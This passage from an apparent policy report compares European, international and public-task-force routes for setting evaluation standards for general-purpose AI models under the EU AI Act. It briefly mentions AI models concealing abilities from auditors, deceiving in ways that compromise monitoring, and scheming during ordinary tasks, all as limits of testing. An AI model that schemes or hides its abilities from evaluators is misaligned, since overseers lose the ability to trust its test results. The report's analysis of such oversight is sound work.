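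| Level | Typical length | What auditors can use | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, its visible reasoning and some internal information | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Versions without safeguards, samples of training logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
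| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, the training data and internal messages about safety | Deception that also compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Independence requirements also rise with the level. At AAL-1, auditors make standard disclosures about conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they need accreditation, income from a range of sources, and a waiting period for staff who move between auditor and developer. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay them.

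Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as an early goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 could be achieved by mid-year with some investment, but they were much less sure about the two highest levels.

METR's September review of Mythos 5.1 seems close to AAL-1. METR relied heavily on what Anthropic told it and had ten business days with the model. For its October assessment, METR had access more like that of an AAL-2 audit, but it published the assessment three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement, and an AAL-2 audit should take months.

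The levels describe the depth of an audit, but a regulator would also need to know what auditors should look for. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has not yet agreed on detailed criteria. Two AAL-2 auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the model that answered 119 of 198 questions correctly. The evaluators' standards are most developed on independence and access, and least developed on the statistical questions that can decide a result.

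### Rules for their own trade

Evaluators have no public mandate, and critics object that they would be regulating themselves. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes the AI Evaluator Forum as twelve self-described leading organisations that have assigned themselves the task of making evaluations credible. People also move between these organisations, the AI companies and the charities that fund the field. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, one of the groups Bak-Coleman examines, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and then ran a donor organisation's AI programme.

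Many of the donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a grave danger. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for these ties. A donor's beliefs don't make a test wrong, but Leicht identifies a more specific conflict in *The AI Eval Political Economy*. The same donors often fund both the evaluators and the policy groups that lobby for compulsory evaluations, so these groups are in effect lobbying for the evaluators' income. Leicht would separate the people who perform evaluations from those who decide when the law should require them.

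This objection applies to standard-setting as well as testing. A developer has reason to prefer cheap and lenient rules, while an evaluator has reason to prefer rules that require a lot of evaluation, preferably by its own methods. Staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch AI helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and moving from AAL-1 to AAL-3 would multiply the price of an audit. They may well be right that the higher levels are necessary, but a public authority would still want someone without a stake in the market to check the argument.

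Another weakness is that the Forum's members know a great deal about testing but don't speak for the patients, workers or small firms that a bad standard would affect. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a member of the Forum, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect companies more than the public and neglect the harms that most affect people.

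The writer SE Gyges makes a harsher version of the objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. Gyges also cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants. The objection about social ties applies both to embedded evaluators and to organisations that write standards, but the objection about authority matters more for embedded evaluators, because a regulator could adopt a standard written by METR and enforce it without METR's help.

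### Accreditation and the lesson of financial audit

One reply is accreditation, in which an outside body certifies that an evaluator is competent and independent, and can withdraw the certificate. Brundage and colleagues suggest several grades, with separate endorsements for specialities. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would both accredit and fund evaluators, so that safety claims no longer depend on vendors the companies have chosen. The European Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on the subject and published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

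Accreditation would make it harder for a provider to hire a friendly amateur or to reject every qualified applicant. But whoever writes the accreditation criteria can have interests too. Desai (2026) asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" in *Schellman CEO*, an article about AI companies' commitments to the White House. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments and would gain if the answer were firms like it.

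Brundage and colleagues therefore also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the United States, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can punish them for bad work. The AI version would be a nonprofit that writes auditing standards, examines the quality of audits and revokes accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards, supplying the public mandate that evaluators lack.

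Financial audit shows that the basic arrangement can work. Companies let outsiders read highly sensitive records, the outsiders use common measures, and investors can compare the results. It also shows what can go wrong. The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, and the German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 when €1.9 billion turned out to be missing. Soder and Oueslati cite both cases as reasons not to rely on internal testing. Yet both companies had outside auditors who had approved their accounts for years, so the cases are better evidence that an outside audit is not enough. Brundage and colleagues draw the more useful lesson that auditors become unreliable when a few large clients provide most of their income. (The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which Soder and Oueslati also have in mind, fit their argument better, because the regulator had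 let Boeing certify much of its own work.)

Until the Enron scandal, the American accountants' professional body wrote the standards for auditing listed companies. In 2002 Congress gave that power to a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The board adopted the profession's existing standards as a stopgap in 2003 and then began to replace them. A public body for AI evaluation could similarly use AEF-1 as its first draft, but evaluators would lose the final say over the standards.

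Brundage and colleagues note that, despite the reform, conflicts of interest persist, auditors still follow procedures at the risk of missing larger problems, and the public expects an audit to rule out fraud when auditors promise much less. The assurance levels are partly meant to prevent that last misunderstanding, since each one lists what an audit cannot detect. The EU does not yet have an equivalent of the PCAOB for AI, and the AI Act creates no board to supervise the evaluators that providers hire.

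## The case for the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC

The EU has a long-established system for writing technical rules. CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical technology) are private non-profit associations. Their members are national organisations, such as the standards bodies DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an entry for one of their AI standards, lists members from 34 countries: the 27 in the EU and seven others, including Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

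CEN and CENELEC's present role in EU law dates from 1985, when the governments of what was then the European Community adopted a "new approach" to product rules. Legislators had been making slow progress trying to agree on technical details product by product. Under the new approach, a law states only the essential requirements, meaning the results a product must achieve or the hazards its maker must deal with. European standards supply the detail. Companies can usually ignore the standards if they show they meet the requirements another way.

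The AI Act takes this approach to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. Article 9, for example, requires a system's remaining risks to be "judged to be acceptable". Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022) explain in *Standard Setting* that a standard could specify who makes this judgement, how they estimate the remaining risk, and when they should consult other people. Article 55 leaves similar details unspecified for GPAI models.

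### From request to presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard normally goes through six steps. The first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, has now completed all six.

| Step | Who acts | Dates for EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission, with the approval of EU governments | May 2023, replaced in June 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21 | Draft ready in October 2025 |
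| Public enquiry | National bodies, which collect comments and vote | Began in late 2025 |
| Formal vote | National bodies | Closed on 11 June 2026 |
| Publication | CEN and CENELEC | July 2026 |
| Assessment and citation | The Commission | Cited on 14 October 2026 |

The Commission discusses a draft request with the standards bodies and other interested groups before adopting the final version. CEN and CENELEC can refuse the request, but according to Pouget and colleagues, standards bodies usually accept, even when they doubt they can meet the deadline.

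Experts from the national bodies then write the text in JTC 21's working groups. CEN and CENELEC don't pay them, and many depend on an employer for their salary and travel costs. A code of conduct requires them to work for the benefit of Europe as a whole, even if their employer would prefer something else. They may not reveal working drafts or ongoing discussions. European Commission officials attend the meetings to check that the text fits the law, but the Commission says they do not help draft it. A draft moves to the next step when the experts agree unanimously or, failing that, reach a consensus.

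During the enquiry, the national bodies vote on the complete draft, gather comments on it and send them to the working group. Countries often ask for opposite changes. The working group's experts can look for a compromise or reject a comment, but a country whose comments are rejected may later vote against the standard. The experts can also delete the disputed passage, but then the standard may no longer cover everything the Commission asked for.

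Normally, the national bodies then hold a second, formal vote. If they reject the text, it can go back for more drafting. Countries that vote yes may still suggest minor edits. Once CEN and CENELEC adopt a standard, their members must make it a national standard without changing it.

A harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission first checks the standard against its own request and the Act. Each harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements and identifies any relevant requirements it does not cover. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, but Digital Policy Alert dates the citation to 14 October, so a company that followed the standard in August had no presumption yet. After a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can still object,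 and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What the Commission has requested

The Commission's requests to JTC 21 cover only high-risk AI systems. The first, from May 2023, was based on the proposal for the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced it to match the final law, but kept the same ten areas:

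- risk management
- the governance and quality of datasets
- record-keeping through automatic logs
- transparency for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management, including monitoring after release
- conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the law

These areas support the Act's rules for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43. The request does not cover Article 55. According to the European Parliament, standards for the other nine areas were still in development in October 2026, after delays that had led CEN and CENELEC to adopt emergency measures.

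As of early December 2026, there is no known request for a GPAI standard. CEN and CENELEC can start a standard on their own initiative, but it would not be a harmonised standard without a request. Choosing these two bodies would therefore mean giving them a new job.

The Commission has chosen to test the Code of Practice first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. It has a good reason to do so, since an early standard would displace the Code before the AI Office had much time to try it out. But waiting also delays any standard, because JTC 21 cannot begin an official draft until the Commission asks for one, and every later step depends on that draft.

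### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286 describes a quality management system, the responsibilities, procedures and records that a company uses to make sure its AI systems comply with the Act. It applies to companies of any size and in any sector. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", which is a strong claim for a management standard.

For example, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went to enquiry, requires the provider of an AI system to assign responsibilities, employ competent staff, check suppliers, track each version of the system, and report serious incidents. Some wording may have changed before publication.

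The part on testing is short. The provider must write test plans that suit the system's intended purpose and the misuse it can reasonably foresee. The plans must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting a result. They must also follow best practice and describe the test conditions so that somebody else can reproduce the test. The provider has to keep written evidence of the results and finish validating the system before release. (Validation means checking that a system can do what its intended purpose requires.)

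A company that sells software for ranking job applicants might have a test plan that requires the software to agree with experienced recruiters on at least 95% of applicants, and to rank men and women with the same qualifications equally. The draft of EN 18286 requires the company to choose these measures and the 95% threshold itself, record them and test against them, but does not provide a figure.

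A similar clause for GPAI models would improve on current practice in at least one way. The provider whose model answered 119 of 198 questions correctly would have to choose among the three rules for handling uncertainty before running the test, so it could not pick the most convenient one after seeing the score. Anthropic would have needed a verifiable measure even for the biology tests that rely on expert ratings, and Mowshowitz could have looked up what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

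But each provider would still choose its own rule, so two companies could give the same score and draw opposite conclusions. The draft also omits or leaves to the provider several matters that are important in testing advanced models:

| Matter | Draft of EN 18286 | What a standard for GPAI models would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | The provider sets it in the test plan | A common rule for uncertainty, or limits from a public authority |
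| Test conditions | The provider describes them so that others can reproduce the test | Details such as the model version, number of attempts, computing time and tools |
| Elicitation | The testing clause does not mention it | A minimum effort to draw out the model's full ability |
| Repeat tests | The provider decides how often to validate | Events or dates that make a new test compulsory |
| Outside testers | The provider sets criteria for suppliers, including ability and track record | Rules on independence and model access |

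EN 18286 may understate what JTC 21 can write, because quality management is one of the most procedural of the ten areas. The committee is preparing a separate document on accuracy, which the draft cites for further information on testing. But the Commission's request leaves much of that document's subject to the provider. The accuracy standard must require providers to choose, declare and reliably measure their own metrics, and has to supply a set of metrics only "where justified".

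### What the European route offers

CEN and CENELEC can offer providers the presumption of conformity, a legal benefit that no other candidate can give by itself. This gives companies a commercial reason to follow even a demanding standard. Following AEF-1, the checklist for independent evaluations, or another company's safety framework brings no comparable legal benefit.

The same benefit would make a weak standard dangerous, because the AI Office, with its small evaluation unit, would have to show that tests which met an official standard were still not good enough. This risk is limited somewhat because the presumption extends only to the requirements a standard covers. If JTC 21 left elicitation out of the text, for instance, the AI Office could still question a provider's elicitation in the ordinary way.

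National voting gives a say to countries that have no leading AI company. A dangerous model could harm people in Latvia or Portugal as easily as people in San Francisco, but Latvians and Portuguese have no vote on Anthropic's thresholds and no seat in the AI Evaluator Forum. They are represented in CEN and CENELEC, at least indirectly, through their national standards bodies. An approved standard also replaces what might have been different rules in each country.

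People outside the committee can comment on a draft standard. Greece's standards body, for example, put the complete draft of EN 18286 on its website. The experts do not have to accept a comment, but if they ignore it, a national body that supports it can normally vote against the standard. Outsiders had no such chance before Anthropic changed its CB-2 threshold. Consumer groups can also take part before the draft is open for comment. One of them, the European group ANEC, contributed to EN 18286 "from the beginning", according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

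This openness has limits, since early drafts are confidential and the national committees that decide how to vote typically charge a fee to join. In November, the EU's Ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that in October 2025, to speed up the AI Act standards, the two bodies decided to allow publication straight after a positive enquiry vote, without a formal vote. If the experts then ignored a country's comments, that country would have no later vote in which to oppose the text.

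The Commission assesses the standards these private associations write, which adds a public check. It can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the Act, and following that standard then gives no presumption of conformity. This is close to the arrangement that Brundage and colleagues propose for an "auditor of auditors".

### A system built for products

Critics can object that this system was designed for products such as boilers and toys, and that advanced AI models are too different. Pouget and colleagues, who don't reject the system, illustrate one difference with food safety. Experts can set a maximum lead content for a type of food, and a laboratory can then test a sample against that figure without knowing much about lead poisoning. Pouget and colleagues doubt that JTC 21 can find similar figures for high-risk AI, because the field is too varied and its products do not have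 a decades-long history on the market. Applying the AI standards will therefore probably require expert judgement, and experts may disagree.

The difficulty is greater for GPAI models, because product standards usually depend on the maker knowing what the product is for. The 2025 request, for example, defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform "the task for which it has been designed". Unlike a hiring tool, a GPAI model has no single task of this kind, and the abilities that matter most for systemic risk, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon, are often ones that its developer never intended.

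The draft of EN 18286 partly addresses this problem by requiring tests for reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider can easily foresee that a malicious user might ask about weapons. But the draft defines misuse as a way of using the system, which does not fit scheming very well, because a model may scheme while its users are giving it ordinary tasks.

Models can also become more capable after release, whereas a boiler that passes its safety test will work in much the same way once installed. The provider may update the model, users may fine-tune their own copies, or somebody may discover a better way to prompt it. The Commission's 2025 request expressly covers AI systems that continue to learn after release, and the draft of EN 18286 has sections on changes to a system and on monitoring after release.

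These provisions deal best with changes that the provider makes itself. The Act's main concept here is "substantial modification", which means an unplanned change to a system that affects its compliance or its intended purpose. If a user found a technique that made Mythos 5.1 much more helpful to a weapons developer, the model would be unchanged, but Anthropic's test results would be out of date. Monitoring might alert the provider to the technique, but a standard for model evaluation would also have to require a new test whenever a significantly better technique becomes known.

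Supporters of the European route can reply that a standard does not need to name any particular test. JTC 21 could fix the procedure and leave the content open. For a biology evaluation, the standard could require a provider to:

- describe the threat and choose the decision rule before testing
- test a version of the model without safeguards
- report the number of attempts, the computing time and the tools
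- repeat the evaluation after a set period, or sooner if somebody finds a better technique

A standard like this would not become obsolete when models became too capable for a particular benchmark. Anthropic could still have dropped its outdated tests of AI research skill, as long as it recorded why and used a suitable replacement. JTC 21 could also give guidance on method without prescribing the test questions. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) gives a similar example for data, where a standard could specify which statistical properties are worth measuring in which contexts.

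This reply mostly answers the objection about change, but the tests could still be bad. A provider could follow every step with an easy or irrelevant test and still be presumed to comply with the law. JTC 21 could reduce this risk by asking for evidence that a test measures what it should, such as results showing that people with the dangerous skill do well and people without it do badly. Dyno Therapeutics' RNA test, which skilled people have also taken, shows that testers can collect at least part of this evidence.

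Alternatively, the standard could refer to a list of approved tests that another organisation keeps up to date. But under the drafting rules in the 2025 request, references to other documents must be clear and specific, and JTC 21 is supposed to avoid chains of them. JTC 21 also cannot claim that a clause covers legal requirements if the clause merely refers to another standard that deals with them. If the Commission put the same rules into a request for GPAI models, a reference to a constantly changing list would probably not confer the presumption of conformity.

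The request's definition of the "state of the art" might also cause trouble. It means good practice based on consolidated findings, and does not necessarily include research that is still experimental. This is sensible for a hiring tool, because a company should not have to adopt every new idea from a laboratory. But many methods for testing advanced models, especially for scheming, are still experimental. A committee that waited for settled practice could produce a sound standard for familiar risks but offer little on the newest ones.

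A reform the Commission proposed in October 2026 could remove some of these obstacles. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the reform would allow more use of technical specifications from outside the European standards bodies, under certain conditions. Companies could use interim documents to support their claims of conformity while a full standard was being prepared, and other standards organisations could help with urgent or highly specialised work. JTC 21 might then be able to build on a document such as AEF-1 instead of starting from nothing. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to consider the proposal.

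## The case for ISO and IEC

CEN and CENELEC can adopt texts from ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), which publish voluntary standards for use worldwide, so JTC 21 does not have to write every standard itself. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, first met in April 2018, three years before CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21. SC 42 is working on several documents about testing AI, including one on systems that generate text.

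### One vote per country

The members of ISO and IEC, like those of CEN and CENELEC, are national organisations. Each country that participates fully in SC 42 has one vote. In *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), Enterprise Singapore expected more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts at SC 42's April meeting, including delegations from the United States, China, Japan and the United Kingdom. The American standards body ANSI runs the secretariat. According to SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the working groups had leaders from countries including Canada, China, Ireland and Japan in November 2024.

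Other organisations can join SC 42 as liaisons, which lets them read its documents and contribute, but not vote. ISO lists the European Commission, Consumers International and the World Trade Organization (WTO) among these liaisons. The Commission can therefore comment on an SC 42 draft, but it cannot send SC 42 a standardisation request.

A full international standard normally passes through six stages:

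| Stage | ISO code | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 10 | Countries vote on whether to start, and several must promise experts |
| Preparation | 20 | A working group writes a draft |
| Committee | 30 | SC 42's members comment on the draft |
| Enquiry | 40 | National bodies vote and comment on the revised draft |
| Approval | 50 | National bodies vote on the final text |
| Publication | 60 | ISO and IEC publish the standard |

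According to ISO (2026), at least 75% of the national bodies that vote must approve a standard at both the enquiry and approval stages. If 35 countries voted, nine opponents could block it. SC 42 can also publish a technical specification, a less final document for subjects that are still developing. A technical specification skips the enquiry stage and needs only two-thirds of the committee's votes, so if 35 countries voted, 12 opponents would be needed to block it.

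The Vienna Agreement of 1991 links ISO's work to CEN's, and a similar agreement links IEC's to CENELEC's. The European bodies can adopt a finished international text, or the two sides can develop one together. In a joint project, one side leads the drafting, then countries on both sides vote on the same text. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists two such projects on language systems, both led by SC 42. Hennessy and Mügge note in *European standardization in flux* that international agreements give ISO and IEC priority in developing harmonised standards. But adoption alone does not give a text the presumption of conformity.

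### SC 42's documents on testing

SC 42 writes most of its testing documents with ISO and IEC's software engineering subcommittee. The main ones are in the ISO/IEC 42119 series. The stages given below for unpublished documents come from ISO's catalogue between February and July 2026, so some documents may have advanced since.

| Document | Subject | Latest known stage | Possible use for a GPAI model |
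|---|---|---|---|
| TS 42119-2 | Applying software-testing standards to AI | Published November 2025 | Planning tests |
| TS 42119-3 | Checking AI systems by formal methods, simulation and evaluation | Second final draft | General guidance |
| TS 42119-7 | Red-teaming | Preparation | The adversarial testing in Article 55 |
| TS 42119-8 | Quality and safety of systems that generate text | Preparation | The closest match, for tests in text |
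| 23282 | Evaluating language systems | Committee draft | Ordinary language tasks |
| 24029-3 | Statistical tests of the robustness of neural networks | Enquiry vote closed | Tests of how stable a model's answers are |
| TS 25568 | Addressing risks in generative AI | Committee draft | Background on risks |
| TR 42106 | Grading benchmarks by a system's complexity and use | Published July 2026 | Background on benchmarks |

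Part 2 is available now, but it is general. It explains how to apply the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series on software testing to AI systems, and uses a system's risks to choose suitable tests (ISO, 2025). Part 3 has taken longer. Its first final draft went back to the committee in October 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and ISO registered a second in February 2026.

Part 8 comes closest to what Article 55 requires. ISO says it covers text systems that respond to prompts, and counts safety as part of their quality. It is also meant to cover red-teaming, interpreting results, and documentation. Singapore put it forward in April 2026 as the first international standard of its kind, but ISO still listed it as a new project with a working-group draft, so no provider can claim to follow it yet.

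Part 8 is about systems, while Article 55 is about models. This is a fairly small problem, because an evaluator has to put a model into some kind of system to test it, even if that is only a program that sends prompts and records answers. Part 8's limitation to text is more serious. The Virology Capabilities Test includes images, and METR's open-ended research task for Mythos 5.1 required the model to do much more than answer a prompt. A provider that followed Part 8 perfectly could still lack a standard method for tests like these. Part 7 may help fill the gap, because its planned guidance on red-teaming is meant to apply to any AI technology, according to its published scope (ISO/IEC, 2025).

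### One test for many regulators

Companies sell GPAI models worldwide, so several governments may ask for evidence about the same model. Suppose the EU, Singapore and South Korea all want to know whether a model could help someone build biological weapons. The EU wants eight attempts at each task, Singapore wants one and South Korea wants 20, and each specifies a different group of human experts for comparison. The provider has to run three studies and recruit scarce experts for each. If the three governments accepted a common method, the provider could run one study and send them all the same report. Each government could still set its own threshold.

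MLCommons, an engineering consortium that develops AI benchmarks, argues that common standards would give developers in Tokyo, researchers in London and procurement officers in São Paulo a shared language. It also thinks standards based on open benchmarks would let start-ups and university laboratories use the same methods as large companies without paying licence fees. MLCommons has an interest in the outcome, since two of the ISO/IEC 42119 documents cite its benchmarks as examples and it is helping to write a third. It is open about this and invites others to join because, it says, the people who take part are the ones who make the standards.

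Singapore's government makes a similar case for Part 8. It wants tests of generative AI to be easier to reproduce and compare, according to MLex's *Singapore proposes global standard for generative-AI testing* (2026). These aims resemble the reproducibility and portability that Paskov and colleagues want from a European task force, and they are not specific to one country.

Some people who work on the European standards also support this approach. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, recommend that European standards import or refer to international clauses wherever possible. That would spare global companies from conflicting rules and bring supporting tools to market sooner. For duties that exist only in EU law, they want precise European text instead.

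Trade law gives the argument some support. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. Its code for standards bodies contains a similar rule. If SC 42 published a suitable method and JTC 21 then wrote a different one, another country could ask the EU to justify the difference. But the agreement covers goods. A model that customers use over the internet may count as a service, and the WTO's rules on standards are looser for services.

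The best political argument for SC 42 is probably that both the United States and China participate in it, because companies in those two countries build most of the leading models. Neither country signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Six countries and ten companies did, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no common risk limits. Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

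Both calls suggest a demand for common arrangements, but neither includes a test method. A government that wanted to carry out the Paris promise would still have to decide how many attempts a model gets and what an outside tester must report. SC 42 could answer these questions without first persuading the United States and China to sign a political declaration.

A common method alone would not end repeated testing, because a regulator could still reject results from abroad. ISO and IEC have experience with this problem too. Laboratories in many fields obtain accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for testing laboratories, and accreditation bodies in different countries recognise each other's decisions. SC 42 is also drafting ISO/IEC 42007, a framework for schemes that certify AI systems. For the most dangerous tests, though, governments may want their own officials to repeat them regardless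 of certification.

### Risk to a company and risk to job applicants

The main evidence against relying on ISO and IEC concerns ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how organisations should manage their use and development of AI. The European Commission examined whether it could support Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The Commission found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in their concepts of risk and their goals for a management system, and concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable.

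ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the organisation chooses its own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. To see the difference, suppose that a company sells software for ranking job applicants, and that a fault makes the software reject 1,000 qualified people a year because they took time off to raise children. Only one in a hundred finds out and wins compensation, at an average of €20,000. The fault therefore costs the company:

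1,000 × 0.01 × €20,000 = €200,000 a year

Suppose also that fixing the fault would cost €500,000 a year. If the company's objective is profit, it can record the risk, compare the two figures and decide to do nothing. But 1,000 people still lose a fair chance of a job, and 990 of them never learn why. Under the AI Act, the company has to start from the harm to those people, whether or not they sue.

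This is the worst case for ISO/IEC 42001. The standard also requires an organisation to assess how its AI could affect individuals and society, and a company can make fair treatment one of its objectives. A conscientious company would then correct the fault. For a regulator, the weakness is that the organisation has so much freedom to decide how much those effects count.

The second difference is therefore one of purpose. An organisation uses ISO/IEC 42001 to manage AI responsibly while pursuing its own goals, whereas Article 17 requires a system that makes the provider's products comply with the law. A company could improve its management every year and keep its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while selling a hiring tool that broke the AI Act.

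JTC 21 therefore wrote EN 18286 for Article 17. ETUC explains that EN 18286 was to be the harmonised standard because the international text, ISO/IEC 42001, did not cover everything the Act requires. CEN and CENELEC also put ISO/IEC 42001 out for enquiry from November 2025 to February 2026, to consider adopting it unchanged. A company that sells AI in Europe and elsewhere may now want to follow both standards, which is the duplication an international standard is supposed to prevent.

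### Whether a test method would fail too

In 2022 the Commission cited the European versions of two ISO standards for medical devices, ISO 13485 on quality management and ISO 14971 on risk management, so the failure does not show that it rejects ISO's management standards in general. ISO 14971 defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm, almost exactly as the AI Act does. An international standard can therefore serve EU law if its authors were trying to solve the same problem as the legislators.

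Much of an evaluation method does not depend on how risk is defined. The margin of error for 119 correct answers out of 198 is about 7 percentage points whether the tester is concerned about harm to the public or to the company. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that a test of an AI system should count as reproducible if the measured properties stay stable, even when the outputs differ. They propose that laboratories report confidence intervals and how much the results vary between runs and between hardware set-ups. SC 42 could write a single set of such rules for every country.

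JTC 21 already divides some of its work this way. SC 42 leads the joint projects on evaluating language systems, statistical tests of robustness and the technical details of logging, while JTC 21 is writing its own standards on the corresponding legal duties, including accuracy and robustness. This suggests Europeans are willing to adopt international methods, although most of these standards are unfinished and the Commission has not yet cited any for the AI Act.

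The definition of risk also affects the choice of tests. Under Part 2 of the ISO/IEC 42119 series, testers select their methods according to risk. A developer that thought mainly of risks to itself might run excellent tests for leaks of customer data and embarrassing answers, but few for biological weapons, whose victims would mostly not be its customers and could probably never recover their losses from it. A standard for Article 55 would therefore have to specify harm to the public as the starting point.

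Tests of quality also create different incentives from tests of danger. ISO/IEC 23282 measures the quality of a language system's results to judge whether it does its job well, and a company will usually try hard to get a high score. Standards authors who are used to such tests may see no need for the minimum level of elicitation that tests of dangerous abilities require.

Another obstacle is the type of document. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards calls for clear text that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and for tests that can verify compliance objectively. Parts 3 and 7 are meant to provide guidance, and a provider that departs from guidance has not clearly failed to comply. Part 8 is meant to contain requirements as well as guidance, but it is a technical specification, and a harmonised standard must be a full European standard. CEN and CENELEC would have to turn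 the specification into one and put it through their own enquiry.

Part 8 is at an early stage, so countries can still ask SC 42 to include minimum elicitation and to define risk as harm to people. If they fail, JTC 21 could write a European standard that adds both requirements to the international method. That standard would probably have to spell them out in full because of the Commission's limits on references.

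## The case for a public task force or a division of the work

Paskov and colleagues propose that a task force of vetted independent experts lead standard-setting, rather than European or international standards bodies. The task force would sit inside the institutions that the AI Act created. Its members could come from universities, civil society, regulators and firms that audit models, and government experts could join in a personal capacity.

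The task force would publish evaluation standards and update them about once a year. It would also help maintain a list of systemic risks, with examples of experiments that could show whether each risk is present. The task force would also say when a standard would not make a certain kind of evaluation safer.

Paskov and colleagues would also have the task force supervise testing done by others. It would approve outside evaluators, review their fitness about once a year and set rules of conduct for them, inspired by the PCAOB, the American audit board. It would audit evaluations, including those by the AI Office, before and after a model's release.

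To set evaluation standards well, members of a public task force would need to know the models. Providers would let them fine-tune models and would give them versions without safeguards, related models, separate components such as moderation filters, and at least a description of the training data. Members could do the most sensitive work in secure rooms on the company's premises. Few other candidates for the role would have this much access to several companies' models.

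However, this would give one group a lot of power. Members from auditing firms would help decide which firms may audit, including their own employers and competitors. Paskov and colleagues list regulatory capture among the usual dangers, but discuss conflict-of-interest rules mainly as something that could slow the group.

### Two possible seats and four assumptions

Paskov and colleagues suggest two places for the task force. One is the Scientific Panel, a group of experts whose duties under Article 68 already include helping to develop methods for evaluating GPAI models. Its members must be independent of the industry, so companies could only advise from outside.

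The other option is the Advisory Forum, which gives the Commission technical advice under Article 67 and can create sub-groups on particular questions. Industry experts can be members, and CEN has a permanent seat, so a text written there could easily reach the European and international standards bodies. Paskov and colleagues do not choose between the Panel, which is more independent, and the Forum, which has wider representation.

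Neither seat would give the task force the power to issue a harmonised standard, so a European standards body would have to adopt the task force's text before the text could create a presumption of conformity. Alternatively, the Commission could put the text into a revised Code of Practice or its own common rules.

The proposal rests on four stated assumptions:

- Good evaluation standards help people assess and reduce risk.
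- Standards have more legitimacy and effect if their authors work inside institutions that can impose them.
- A dedicated group with many kinds of members produces better standards than a series of separate negotiations.
- The benefits of the task force exceed its costs.

Supporters of any candidate could accept that good standards help. The assumptions about institutions and membership count against standards written by companies or evaluators alone, but much less against JTC 21, because it also brings different interests together and its standards can gain legal force. Anyone who prefers the task force to JTC 21 has to believe that the task force would be faster, more expert or more independent.

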